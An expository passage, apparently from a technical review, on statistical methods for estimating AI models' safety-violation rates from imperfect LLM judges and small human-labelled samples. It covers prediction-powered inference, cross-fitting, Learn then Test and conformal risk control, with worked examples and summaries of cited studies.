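The FAIR Universe competition tested these ideas on data that entrants hadn't seen. Entrants had to give a 68.27% interval for the Higgs signal strength in simulated collisions (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024, *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*). The organisers distorted the data with six nuisance parameters, including detector miscalibrations and changes in the amount of background, whose values the entrants didn't know. They provided 280 million simulated events and a program for applying the distortions.

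Scores rewarded narrow intervals and penalised coverage that differed from 68.27% by more than chance would explain, so an entrant could not win with a very narrow interval that was usually wrong. The penalty was steeper for too little coverage than for too much, because physicists consider it worse to understate an uncertainty than to overstate it. Few AI benchmarks score error bars, and this rule shows one way to do it.

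For the final ranking, the organisers ran every entry on a new dataset. A team from Vienna's Institute of High Energy Physics and Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois scored −0.582 and −0.576, where higher is better. The difference was within the noise, so they shared first place. Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University came third with −2.16. On the public leaderboard, the three had scored 0.878, 0.823 and 0.179. The final round used 100 times as many trials, and the penalty for wrong coverage becomes stricter as the number of trials grows, so the drop in scores is not evidence of overfitting.

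The Vienna team used a profile likelihood. One network estimated how likely each collision was to come from each physical process, and other fitted functions described how the six distortions changed those probabilities. They also divided the data into six parts, two rich in Higgs bosons and four that mainly helped determine the nuisance parameters.

Benato and colleagues say the competition's main limitation is that it covered only "known unknowns", because entrants knew every kind of distortion and could simulate it exactly. A developer correcting a safety rate rarely has a program that can simulate how a new model's responses will mislead the judge. Benato and colleagues also found that entrants had cut off their intervals at a signal strength of 3, the highest value the competition used, a cutoff that would make no sense in a real measurement.

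### Constrained likelihood for LLM judges

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the joint likelihood to LLM judges. The labelled set is a random sample of the model's responses, so it contains information about both the true rate and the judge's errors. The likelihood has one term for each combination of human label and judge's verdict, plus terms for the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled responses.

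We can estimate θ by counting the violations in the labelled sample or by correcting the flagged rate for the classifier's errors. The two estimates usually differ somewhat, and maximum likelihood combines them by fitting θ, the sensitivity and the specificity together. For the example's judge, with 300 random labels and 10,000 judged responses, the large-sample formula gives the combined estimate a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.05 for the direct count alone and about 1.2 for the corrected flagged rate (the Rogan–Gladen estimate).

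Shen and colleagues also restrict the judge's two error rates to plausible ranges, a method they call constrained maximum likelihood. Each range is a 75% Bayesian credible interval calculated from the human labels, starting from the assumption that all error rates are equally likely. For six false alarms among 200 harmless responses, the range would be about 2.1% to 4.9%. The method searches within these ranges for the combination of rates with the highest likelihood. It rules out any value outside them, whereas a Gaussian constraint term only makes distant values less likely.

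The paper's theory covers the simpler case in which the developer fixes the error rates at single values. If those values are correct, the estimate becomes much more precise, and the standard error in the example would fall from 0.8 points to 0.26. Wrong values bias the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias. Errors in the false positive rate matter most when violations are rare. By the paper's formulas, fixing that rate would help in the example only if the assumed value were within about 0.7 points of the true one. A random sample of 300 responses would include about 290 harmless ones, and estimating the rate from those gives a standard error of 1.0 point, so the developer would need another source of information.

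The experiments use interval constraints on some of the same data as Feng and colleagues' certification test. The constraints reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% on Jigsaw and around 9% on SafeRLHF, compared with prediction-powered inference and related methods. This error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels.

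Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and fitting the error rates separately in each group helped more. The mean squared error fell by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce. A judge presumably makes fewer mistakes when it is confident, and a single pair of error rates ignores this.

However, the ranges that constrain the error rates come from human labels already in the likelihood, so they add no new information about the judge. They make the estimate more stable by keeping the error rates close to the values estimated from the labels, but they also add some bias. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse of the labels, and their main results compare the accuracy of the estimates, not the coverage of intervals. An ordinary profile-likelihood interval computed within these ranges could be too narrow because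 it would treat their uncertain limits as known.

None of the methods for LLM judges described so far reports a profile-likelihood interval for a safety rate. Lee and colleagues and Feng and colleagues use normal approximations, and Shen and colleagues use the likelihood mainly to find the best estimate. The closest precedent is in education, where *Inference for Error-Prone Count Data* (Yang, Vu and colleagues, 2025) models the errors that people and speech-recognition software make when counting the words a child reads correctly, and suggests profile-likelihood intervals for the two accuracy rates. Computing an interval for a safety rate would need only a little more work, since the calculation for the example has three unknowns and takes a fraction of a second.

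## Correcting the count with labelled residuals

A developer who has human labels for a random sample of responses can correct the flagged rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The developer measures how much the judge's flagged rate exceeds the human-labelled violation rate in the sample, then subtracts that difference from the flagged rate on the reporting set. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which works for any machine-learned prediction, including an LLM judge's verdict.

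The idea predates its name, and Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, trace it to medical research on surrogate outcomes, which are cheap measurements that stand in for expensive ones. In the 1980s, for example, heart researchers considered using the peak blood level of an enzyme as a surrogate for damage to the heart muscle. By 1994, statisticians had worked out how to combine a surrogate measured on everyone with the true outcome measured on a few. A judge's verdict is likewise a surrogate for a human label.

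### Subtracting the average error

Count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, and count a violation as 1 and a harmless response as 0. The residual of a labelled response is the judge's verdict minus the human label, so it is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed violation and 0 when the judge is right. The PPI estimate is

θ = (flagged rate on the reporting set) − (average residual on the labelled sample).

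Suppose the judge again flags 600 of 10,000 responses, but the 300 labelled responses are now a random sample instead of 100 violations and 200 harmless responses. Ten of the 300 are violations, and the judge flags nine of them. It also flags nine of the 290 harmless responses. With nine false flags and one missed violation, the average residual is (9 − 1)/300, or 2.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 6.0% flag rate gives an estimate of 3.3%.

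This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample and were not used in the tuning. This is because the average residual in such a sample equals, in expectation, the gap between the flagged rate and the true rate. In Nachman's terms, a worse judge makes the estimate less precise but not less accurate.

The variance has two parts, one for each set of responses:

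Var(θ) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(residual)/m,

where n is the number of reported responses and m the number of labelled ones. In the example the standard error is 1.07 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the second part.

Counting the violations in the labelled sample gives 10/300, or 3.3%, with a standard error of 1.04 points. Adding 10,000 verdicts from a judge that is right 97% of the time makes the estimate slightly less precise. The judge makes as many errors in the sample as there are violations, ten of each, so the average residual is about as noisy as the violation count. When violations are rare, PPI in this form helps only if the judge's false positives and false negatives together are rarer than the violations.

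### Giving the judge a smaller weight

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by relying on the judge only as much as its verdicts deserve. The estimate becomes

θ = (share of violations in the labelled sample) + λ × (flagged rate on the reporting set − flagged rate on the labelled sample).

Setting λ = 0 gives the human count, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. Chen and colleagues minimise the variance by setting λ to the covariance between verdict and label divided by the variance of the verdict, times n/(n + m). In the example, λ is 0.028/0.0564 × 0.97, or about 0.48. This reduces the standard error to 0.79 points, which a human count would need about 516 labels to match.

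The weight reflects how many extra violations one extra flag represents. Half of the judge's flags are right, and hardly any unflagged responses are violations, so an extra flag represents about half an extra violation, whereas plain PPI counts it as a whole one.

In the example, the judge flags 6% of each set, so every value of λ gives the same estimate. Suppose instead that the labelled sample contained 12 violations, and the judge flagged 11 of them plus 10 harmless responses. The human count would be 4.0%. But the judge would have flagged 7% of the labelled sample and only 6% of the reporting set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more violations than usual. PPI++ would subtract about half of that one-point difference, giving 3.5%, while plain PPI would subtract all of it, giving 3.0%.

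Chen and colleagues prove that, for a judge that answers yes or no, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as fitting θ, sensitivity and specificity by maximum likelihood. No other well-behaved estimator is more precise without further assumptions. So a developer with a random labelled sample gets nearly the same estimate from PPI++, which doesn't model the judge's errors, as from modelling those errors jointly with the true rate.

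A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 1.8% to 4.9%, but the normal approximation is rough with only ten violations. Chen and colleagues compute their intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 100% and gives 2.1% to 5.3%. The profile likelihood gives about 1.9% to 5.0%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is below 5% by all three methods, so the model would now pass the 5% limit that it failed in the previous two sections. It would pass with no more labels than before because the number of violations in a random sample is itself evidence about the true rate.

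A random sample is much less useful when violations are very rare. If one response in a thousand were a violation, 300 random labels would include no violations about 74% of the time. The covariance would then be zero, so the weight would be too, and PPI++ would return a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Plain PPI would still subtract the false alarms, but it could return a negative rate.

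### Choosing which responses to label

Responses don't all need the same chance of being selected for labelling, as long as the developer knows each chance and weights the responses accordingly. The developer can therefore select flagged responses at a higher rate. In the example, most of the doubt is about whether flags are right, but only about 18 of 300 randomly selected responses are flagged.

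Suppose the developer draws 100 of the 600 flagged responses and 200 of the 9,400 unflagged ones for labelling. Each labelled flagged response represents six responses, and each labelled unflagged response represents 47. If half of the flags are correct and 0.35% of the unflagged responses are violations, as in the example, the standard error falls from 0.79 percentage points to about 0.51.

This design is weakest at estimating how many violations the judge misses. About half of the time, a sample of 200 unflagged responses would contain no violations, and the usual formula would put the judge's misses at zero. Such a sample is still compatible with up to 1.5% of unflagged responses being violations, which would add 1.4 points to the true rate. The interval should therefore use exact binomial limits for the unflagged part.

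The judge's threshold also affects the standard error of the corrected estimate. The stricter threshold from the previous section had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%. With 300 random labels, it would lower the standard error of plain PPI from 1.07 points to about 0.72, because the judge would make errors on only about 1.5% of responses. The standard error of PPI++ would fall less, from 0.79 to 0.69.

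### Why reused labels make the residuals too small

PPI assumes that the judge treats the labelled responses the same as the others. Tuning on the same labels breaks this assumption. Suppose an LLM assistant revises the judge's prompt on the 300 labelled responses, and the new rules remove four of the nine false alarms in that set but change no other verdicts. The judge still flags 6% of the reporting set, but the average residual drops from 2.7 to 1.3 points, so the estimate rises from 3.3% to 4.7%. The reported standard error also drops, from 1.07 to 0.85 points, because fewer residuals differ from zero.

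In the extreme case, the prompt memorises all 300 human labels. Every residual is then zero, and PPI returns the raw flagged rate of 6% with a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. Although the correction would change nothing, the developer could truthfully report that it was based on 300 human labels.

PPI++ is affected less because it gives the judge's output less weight. With a weight λ of 0.48, removing the four false alarms would shift the estimate by about 0.6 points instead of 1.3. But a tuned judge also agrees too well with the labels used to calculate λ, which raises the weight. Even with a frozen judge, calculating λ from the same labels introduces a slight bias, since Chen and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness requires a weight chosen independently of those labels.

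Lee and Kim (2026), in *MEC*, list this label reuse as one of two main weaknesses of PPI when the developer has no ready-made predictor. Training a flexible model on the same labels used to compute its residuals can bias the estimate, distort the variance and produce an interval that misses its nominal coverage. The other weakness is that PPI loses precision when predictions are poor, which PPI++ addresses by weighting.

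### Cross-fitting

The simple fix is to tune on some labels and compute residuals on the rest. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, object that this wastes the labels used for tuning. Their method, cross-prediction, uses every label for both purposes, but computes each label's residual with a classifier that was not tuned on that label.

With 300 labels and ten folds, the developer would proceed as follows:

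1. Divide the labelled responses at random into ten groups of 30.
2. Tune ten judges, each on the 270 labels outside one group.
3. Run each judge on the 30 labelled responses that it was not tuned on, and record the residuals.
4. Run all ten judges on the reporting set and average their flagged rates.
5. Subtract the average of the 300 residuals.

In symbols, for K folds,

θ = (1/K) Σ (flagged rate of judge k on the reporting set) − (1/m) Σ (verdict of the held-out judge on response i − label of response i).

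Each judge's 30 held-out responses are as new to it as the reporting set, so its average residual on them is an unbiased estimate of its overcount on the reporting set. The average over the ten judges is also unbiased. If the judges badly overfit their 270 labels, the residuals get larger and the interval gets wider, but the estimates stay unbiased.

Cross-fitting can give a much smaller standard error than a plain split. If the developer in the example tuned the judge on 150 labels and used the other 150 for PPI++, the standard error would be about 1.11 points. The developer would do better to drop the judge and count violations in all 300 labels, which gives a standard error of 1.04. With cross-fitting, the standard error would be close to 0.79, assuming the tuned judges are about as good as the example's judge.

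Zrnic and Candès compared the methods by estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Field visits supplied the true labels for some parcels of land, and a model predicted forest loss on the others from satellite images. They repeated the analysis on 100 random divisions of the data, with 319, 638 or 957 labels. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than the labels alone or PPI with a plain split. Its intervals also varied less between repetitions, because the result of a plain split depends on which labels fall on which side.

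How well cross-fitting transfers to LLM judges depends on who does the tuning. A program that rewrites prompts, such as *AutoRefine*, can run ten times on different labels, but a developer who has read all 300 disagreements can't forget 30 of them, so dividing the labels into folds afterwards doesn't help. Cross-fitting is easiest when only the threshold is tuned, because the judge's scores already exist and the developer only has to repeat the threshold search ten times, leaving out a different fold each time. Kim and colleagues could have done this with the 300 labels in *ObjexMT*. Responses to the same prompt should all go into one fold, since otherwise the tuning could exploit information about the held-out responses.

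Running ten judges on the reporting set takes ten times as many judge calls as running one. Lee and Kim allow a version with fewer calls, in which the count comes from one judge tuned on all the labels and the residuals come from the ten others. The residuals then describe slightly different judges from the one that produced the count, so the exact guarantee of unbiasedness no longer applies. This hardly matters if tuning on 270 labels gives nearly the same judge as tuning on 300, but prompt rewriting can be erratic.

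The interval also depends on the judges being fairly stable. Lee and Kim describe the held-out residuals as independent given the fitted models. That is true within a fold, but each label also helps tune the judges for the other nine folds, so residuals in different folds are linked. This doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the usual standard error only approximately right, and the approximation could be poor if a few labels can change the judge a great deal.

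### Using more than a yes or no

Ji and colleagues show that most versions of PPI follow one formula and differ only in what they use to predict the human label. Plain PPI uses the judge's verdict as it stands, and PPI++ uses the verdict times a constant. The best choice is the average human label among responses with the same judge output. PPI++ achieves this for a yes-or-no verdict. It generally doesn't for a score from 1 to 5, because the share of responses that humans label as violations may change much more between scores 4 and 5 than between 1 and 2.

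Recalibrated PPI learns from the human labels how the judge's flags relate to actual violations, using cross-fitting so that no response is corrected by a model fitted to its own label. It can also use other information, such as the language of a response. If half of the judge's English flags are right but only a fifth of its Swahili flags, the method can count them differently. In large samples it is never less precise than the human labels alone, even if it learns the relationship badly. That guarantee depends on having enough labels in each group, and 300 labels with ten violations would support little more than a single weight.

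Lee and Kim reach a similar result by weighting the labelled responses instead. After cross-fitting, they choose weights as close to equal as possible that make the labelled sample match the population in size and average prediction. In the earlier sample with 21 flags, this would reduce the flagged responses' share of the total weight from 7% to 6%. The weighted share of violations would be 3.5%, the same as with PPI++. In Lee and Kim's simulations, the method came close to its nominal coverage, with narrower intervals than plain or cross-fitted PPI.

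### Uncertainty in a calibrated score

Estimating how a judge's scores relate to the truth adds another source of error, because a different labelled sample would give a different estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) measured how much leaving out this error reduces the coverage of confidence intervals. The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and responses from five configurations of Llama models. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 scores replaced human labels, so coverage here means how often an interval contains the average GPT-5 score.

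The study's "direct" estimator uses the responses scored by both the judge and GPT-5 to fit a function that predicts GPT-5's score from the judge's and never decreases as the judge's score rises. It then applies the function to every response and averages the results. The benchmark repeated this 50 times for each combination of five sample sizes and five labelled shares, from 5% to 100%.

Nominal 95% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value. The direct estimator's intervals contained it 85% of the time, or 86% when the function also took account of response length. Several other estimators exceeded 98%, but higher coverage is not necessarily better. One of them, which reweights old responses from one model to estimate the quality of another, reached 98.3% because its intervals were very wide, and it ranked pairs of models correctly only 38% of the time, worse than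 guessing. A combination of doubly robust estimators, which pair such reweighting with a prediction model, came closest to the 95% target, at about 96%. These coverage figures exclude one configuration that was designed to give unhelpful answers.

To include the uncertainty in the fitted function, Landesberg adds two variances. One is the ordinary sampling variance of the average, with the function held fixed. The other comes from a jackknife: leave out one fold of labels, refit the function, recompute the average, and repeat for each fold. With V(k) as the result without fold k, the added variance is

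(K − 1)/K × Σ (V(k) − average of the V(k))².

When only 5% of the responses had labels, this part made up more than half of the total.

The jackknife still left coverage ten points short, because it measures how much the estimate varies but doesn't remove its bias. The paper's January 2026 revision corrects for bias by adding the average held-out residual to the estimate, as in cross-fitted PPI. Residuals from the full fit wouldn't work, because the fitting method forces them to average exactly zero on the labelled responses, regardless of the errors on other responses. The revision also replaces the jackknife with a bootstrap, which redraws the prompts 2,000 times and refits the function each time.

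The table compares three ways of computing the interval for the direct estimator, over eight combinations of sample size and labelled share.

| Interval | Coverage (target 95%) |
|---|---|
| Fitted function treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Jackknife variance added | 70–89% |
| Held-out residuals and bootstrap | 93–99% |

The first row applies to a developer who calibrates a judge's scores and then reports only the sampling error of the reporting set. The study measured average quality on a continuous scale, so it can't show how well the result in the last row would hold for rare violations.

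### Residuals or error rates?

Residual correction is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the labelled sample is random. Chen and colleagues prove this for plain PPI, at every true rate and for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. In the example, all four estimates are 3.3%, with the following standard errors.

| Method, with 300 random labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
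|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.22 |
| Plain PPI | 1.07 |
| Human labels alone | 1.04 |
| PPI++ | 0.79 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labelled sample only to measure the judge's errors, and doesn't use the number of violations in the sample. Its disadvantage relative to PPI methods is largest for weak judges, because it divides by Youden's J, which is small for them. Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 responses with 20, 100 or 200 labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. When both were 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. The true rates ran from 10% to 90%, so the simulations give little evidence about a model that breaks a rule 3% of the time.

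They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. A tenth of the votes is only 41 to 49 labels, but counting these alone would give a narrower interval, about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges seem to have been too weak to add anything, and PPI++ helped mainly by widening the intervals less than the other two methods did.

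Feng and colleagues accept that their certification test, which estimates sensitivity and specificity explicitly, "sacrifices some raw statistical power" compared with PPI. They think the loss is worth it to know how the judge fails and be able to choose a better one. That is a good reason to estimate the error rates, but a weaker reason to base the published figure on them. The same 300 labels used to calculate the residuals also show that the judge caught nine of the ten violations and wrongly flagged nine of the 290 harmless responses. A developer can publish those counts next to a PPI++ estimate.

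Using error rates has a stronger advantage over using the average residual when the labelled sample isn't random. In the original running example, the judge flagged 90 of the 100 violations in the calibration set and 6 of the 200 harmless responses. With 6 false positives and 10 missed violations, the average residual is (6 − 10)/300, or −1.3 points, so plain PPI would correct the flagged rate from 6% up to 7.3%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same labels is 3.4%. The estimates differ because the calibration set has a disproportionate share of violations, which distorts the average residual but not sensitivity or specificity.

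Landesberg tested this on 9,999 pairs of answers, of which the first answer won about 51%. When the first answer won the same share of the labelled sample, the calibrated scores had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. When Landesberg changed the share in the labelled sample to 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimate was off by 14 points in the direction of the change, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points on average.

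The same weakness limits how far a developer can reuse residuals for another model. Suppose a second model breaks the rule in 20% of its responses, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. The judge would flag about 20.5% of the second model's responses, because missed violations nearly cancel the false alarms. Subtracting the first model's average residual of 2.7 points would give 17.8%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 20%. Residual correction therefore needs a new random sample of labelled responses for every model, whereas error-rate correction can reuse one calibration set if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both.

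## Tuning and reporting on the same data with a correction for the search

Cross-fitting uses every label for both tuning and measurement, but never measures a judge on labels that helped tune it. Some statisticians allow a judge to be tuned and measured on the same labels if the developer counts the thresholds tried and applies a stricter test the more there are. This appeals to a developer who has only a few hundred labels and doesn't want to set half of them aside.

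### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Suppose a judge returns a score, and the developer wants a threshold with a miss rate (the share of violations left unflagged, or 1 − q1) of at most 10%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
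2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that its true miss rate is above 10%.
3. Run the frozen judge on the labelled violations, count the misses at each threshold, and compute a p-value, which is the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly 10%.
4. Decide which thresholds pass, using a rule that keeps the probability of passing even one bad threshold to at most 5%.
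5. Choose any threshold that passed.

A response is either missed or not, so the p-value is an exact binomial probability. The guarantee therefore holds for small samples and for any judge, however poor. If the judge is poor enough, though, no threshold is likely to pass.

With 95% probability, every threshold that passes has a true miss rate of at most 10%. The developer can therefore reuse the same labels to choose among these thresholds, for instance by picking the one with the fewest false positives. The guarantee doesn't cover the chosen threshold's false positive rate, and the estimate of that rate from these labels will tend to be too low. To control both rates, the developer tests both at each threshold and uses the larger p-value.

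### An example with 300 labelled violations

Suppose the developer has 300 labelled violations and 20 candidate thresholds. A threshold with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 30 violations on average. If the developer relied on the observed rate alone, they would accept any threshold with 30 or fewer misses.

The test is stricter for a single threshold chosen in advance. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of 21 or fewer misses would be 4.6%, and the probability of 22 or fewer would be 7.0%. The threshold therefore passes at the 5% level only if it has 21 or fewer misses, an observed miss rate of at most 7%.

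With Bonferroni's correction, each of the 20 thresholds has to pass at the 0.25% level. The probability of 15 or fewer misses is 0.13%, and that of 16 or fewer is 0.27%, so the limit is 15 misses, or a miss rate of 5%. Without the search, the limit would be six misses, or two percentage points, higher.

| Thresholds tested | Level of each test | Misses allowed among 300 violations |
|---|---|---|
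| 1 | 5% | 21 (7.0%) |
| 5 | 1% | 18 (6.0%) |
| 20 | 0.25% | 15 (5.0%) |
| 100 | 0.05% | 13 (4.3%) |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 11 (3.7%) |

The correction becomes stricter only slowly as the number of thresholds grows, but it matters even with 20. A threshold with a true miss rate of 5% would pass the single test about 95% of the time and the corrected test only about 57% of the time. The developer would need roughly 760 labelled violations to allow an observed miss rate of 7% with 20 thresholds.

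The alternative is to choose a threshold on 150 violations and test only that one on the other 150. The limit would then be eight misses, or 5.3%. With 20 candidates, correcting for the search therefore lowers the allowed miss rate about as much as splitting the data does. The correction lowers it less than splitting with five candidates and more with 100.

### Testing the thresholds in order

Bonferroni's correction does not account for how similar neighbouring thresholds are, so the true probability of passing a bad threshold is usually well below 5%, and the test is stricter than it needs to be.

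Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration labels, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The natural order for the miss rate is from the lowest threshold up, because raising the threshold can only add misses. The table gives invented counts for five neighbouring thresholds out of the 20.

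| Threshold | Misses among 300 | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12 | 0.0001 | pass | pass |
| 0.35 | 15 | 0.0013 | pass | pass |
| 0.40 | 19 | 0.017 | fail | pass |
| 0.45 | 21 | 0.046 | fail | pass |
| 0.50 | 26 | 0.25 | fail | fail |

The fixed-sequence test allows 21 misses at every threshold, the same number as a test of a single threshold. Searching over thresholds therefore doesn't make the limit stricter for the miss rate of one frozen judge.

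Twenty different prompts have no natural order, so the developer could rank them on separate tuning data and test the most promising first. A bad ranking doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but if the first prompt fails, the procedure stops without passing any. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order and dividing the 5% among them. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing passed bad candidates no more often than it should and was much more powerful than Bonferroni's correction.

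The method in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) needs neither a preset order of candidates nor a separate correction for each one. Its classifier has two thresholds and leaves items with scores between them undecided. The method uses a martingale, a random process with no tendency to drift up or down, to bound the probability that any pair of thresholds with too high an error rate passes. It controls the error rate separately for each true class, among the items that the classifier decides. The guarantee therefore still holds if the share of violations changes, as long as the kinds of violations and harmless responses do not. To produce a safety rate this way, people would still have to label a sample of the undecided responses.

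### Controlling the average miss rate

Conformal risk control has a similar purpose but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected miss rate, which is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The developer takes the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (labelled violations + 1) ≤ target.

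With 300 violations and a target of 10%, this allows 29 misses instead of 21, and the expected miss rate is just under 10%. But if no two responses have the same score, the true miss rate of the chosen threshold exceeds 10% for about 47% of calibration sets. Learn then Test limits this to at most 5% of calibration sets.

An experiment on finding polyps in images of the gut shows the spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 images, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits. Some of that spread comes from measuring the result on a sample of 781 images.

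An average guarantee suits a developer who recalibrates often and cares about the long run. The high-probability version is more useful for one published figure from one calibration set. Conformal risk control also requires an error that can't increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, but the share of flags that are wrong may not. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition to a form of stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one labelled item has little effect on the result.

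### Estimating the optimism with a bootstrap

None of these tests corrects the estimate itself. If the chosen threshold missed 15 of the 300 violations, the developer can claim a miss rate of at most 10%, but the observed 5% is probably still too low. A bootstrap estimates by how much:

1. Choose the threshold on all the labels and record its measured performance.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from the labelled items, with replacement, and repeat the whole choice on it.
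3. Measure the newly chosen threshold on the resample and on the original labels, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The average difference is the estimated optimism, which the developer subtracts from the performance in step 1.

This correction usually works well for a simple choice such as a threshold, but it is an approximation with no finite-sample guarantee. It can fail when the tuning is flexible, because each resample contains about 63% of the original items, so most of the original labels are not new to the tuned judge. Suppose tuning makes a judge memorise every label it sees, and the judge is right on 85% of other responses. It would score 100% on each resample and about 94.5% on the original labels. The estimated optimism would therefore be 5.5 points instead of the true 15, and the corrected accuracy would be 94.5% instead of 85%.

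The bootstrap also can't produce mistakes that the judge didn't make on the labelled data. If the chosen judge missed none of the labelled violations, it would miss none in any resample. Like cross-fitting, the bootstrap doesn't work if a person revised the prompt by hand.

Cross-validation avoids scoring a cutoff on the same data used to choose it. *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis* (2019) tests it on simulated diagnostic scores, with the cutoff chosen to maximise Youden's J. In one scenario, the true sensitivity of the chosen cutoffs averaged 83.8%, while estimates from the data used to choose them averaged 86.6%. Fivefold cross-validation estimates averaged 83.8%. Holding out a third of the sample was also nearly unbiased, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 8 for cross-validation.

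### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured how much the correction reduces performance on a real task. Hospital monitors raise alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, but 71% of the 5,037 alarms in their dataset were false. They trained a classifier to silence false alarms and wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. Their grid contained 885 rules, each combining one of 59 thresholds on the classifier's probability with one of 15 thresholds on a signal-quality score. Bonferroni's correction therefore requires each rule to pass at a level of about 0.006%.

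They repeated the analysis 15 times with different data splits and random seeds. When they chose and tested rules on the same pool of about 1,555 labelled alarms, at least one rule passed in 11 of the 15 runs. When they chose a rule on one part of the data and tested it on the other, it passed in only one run.

This comparison probably overstates how much splitting the data reduces the number of successful runs. The split version appears to have kept the correction for 885 rules when choosing a rule, although testing one rule on fresh data needs no correction. When Syed and Yasaei first used the selection data to pick a smaller grid, eight runs succeeded. Dropping the signal-quality score left 59 rules and gave 14 successes with pooled data and six with a split. Including the score had required a larger correction without finding better rules.

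Results were worse without the correction. Choosing the largest threshold whose observed rate met the 5% limit produced a rate above 5% on new data in two thirds of the runs. Exact bounds without a correction for the search failed in three of 14. Rules that passed Learn then Test stayed within the limit in every run.

Fixed-sequence testing was useless here because the number of silenced alarms changes with the threshold. The lowest threshold often silenced none, which left nothing to test, and the procedure stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs. In the miss-rate example, by contrast, every threshold is tested on the same 300 violations.

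The limit in this study applies to the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, which can be low even when the miss rate is high. When Syed and Yasaei relaxed the limit to 10%, 6.8% of the silenced alarms were genuine, but these were 16% of all genuine alarms (690 of 4,323). The difference matters even more for a fairly safe model. If only 3.4% of its responses are violations, a judge that flags nothing meets a 5% limit on violations among unflagged responses.

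### Bounds for a whole family of rules

The same correction can give an upper limit for every candidate instead of a pass or a fail. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) studied 315 rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier that was right on 92.9% of test images. The rules covered every combination of five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes. Gogulapati fixed all of them before using the calibration labels. With 95% confidence, all 315 limits hold at once, so the limit for the chosen rule holds however it was chosen.

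With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit on errors, one of the best rules accepted 846 images, and the classifier got 15 of them wrong. Had this been the only rule tested, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 2.7%. Correcting for the search over 315 rules raised the bound to 4.0%. The rule accepted 84.8% of 10,000 test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. The best rule of this type accepted 80.6% of the test images when chosen with 500 calibration images, and 70.8% with 250. With 250, two of the five scores produced no acceptable rule. All the results come from one trained classifier.

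### A threshold scan that loses the guarantee

A common shortcut is to compute an ordinary 95% bound at every threshold and keep the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited this shortcut on models that choose among written options and report a confidence. A system acts on the model's answer if the confidence is above a threshold, with a promised accuracy, such as 95%, on those answers.

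In each of 190 evaluations, Brom drew thousands of calibration samples and checked how often the chosen threshold fell short of the promise. A method failed an evaluation if this happened clearly more than 5% of the time. Choosing a threshold by its observed accuracy failed in 147 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none. The scan has no general guarantee, but with a Bayesian version of the bound it failed in only one evaluation, and six were inconclusive. It also let the system act on more answers than Learn then Test did in 128 evaluations.

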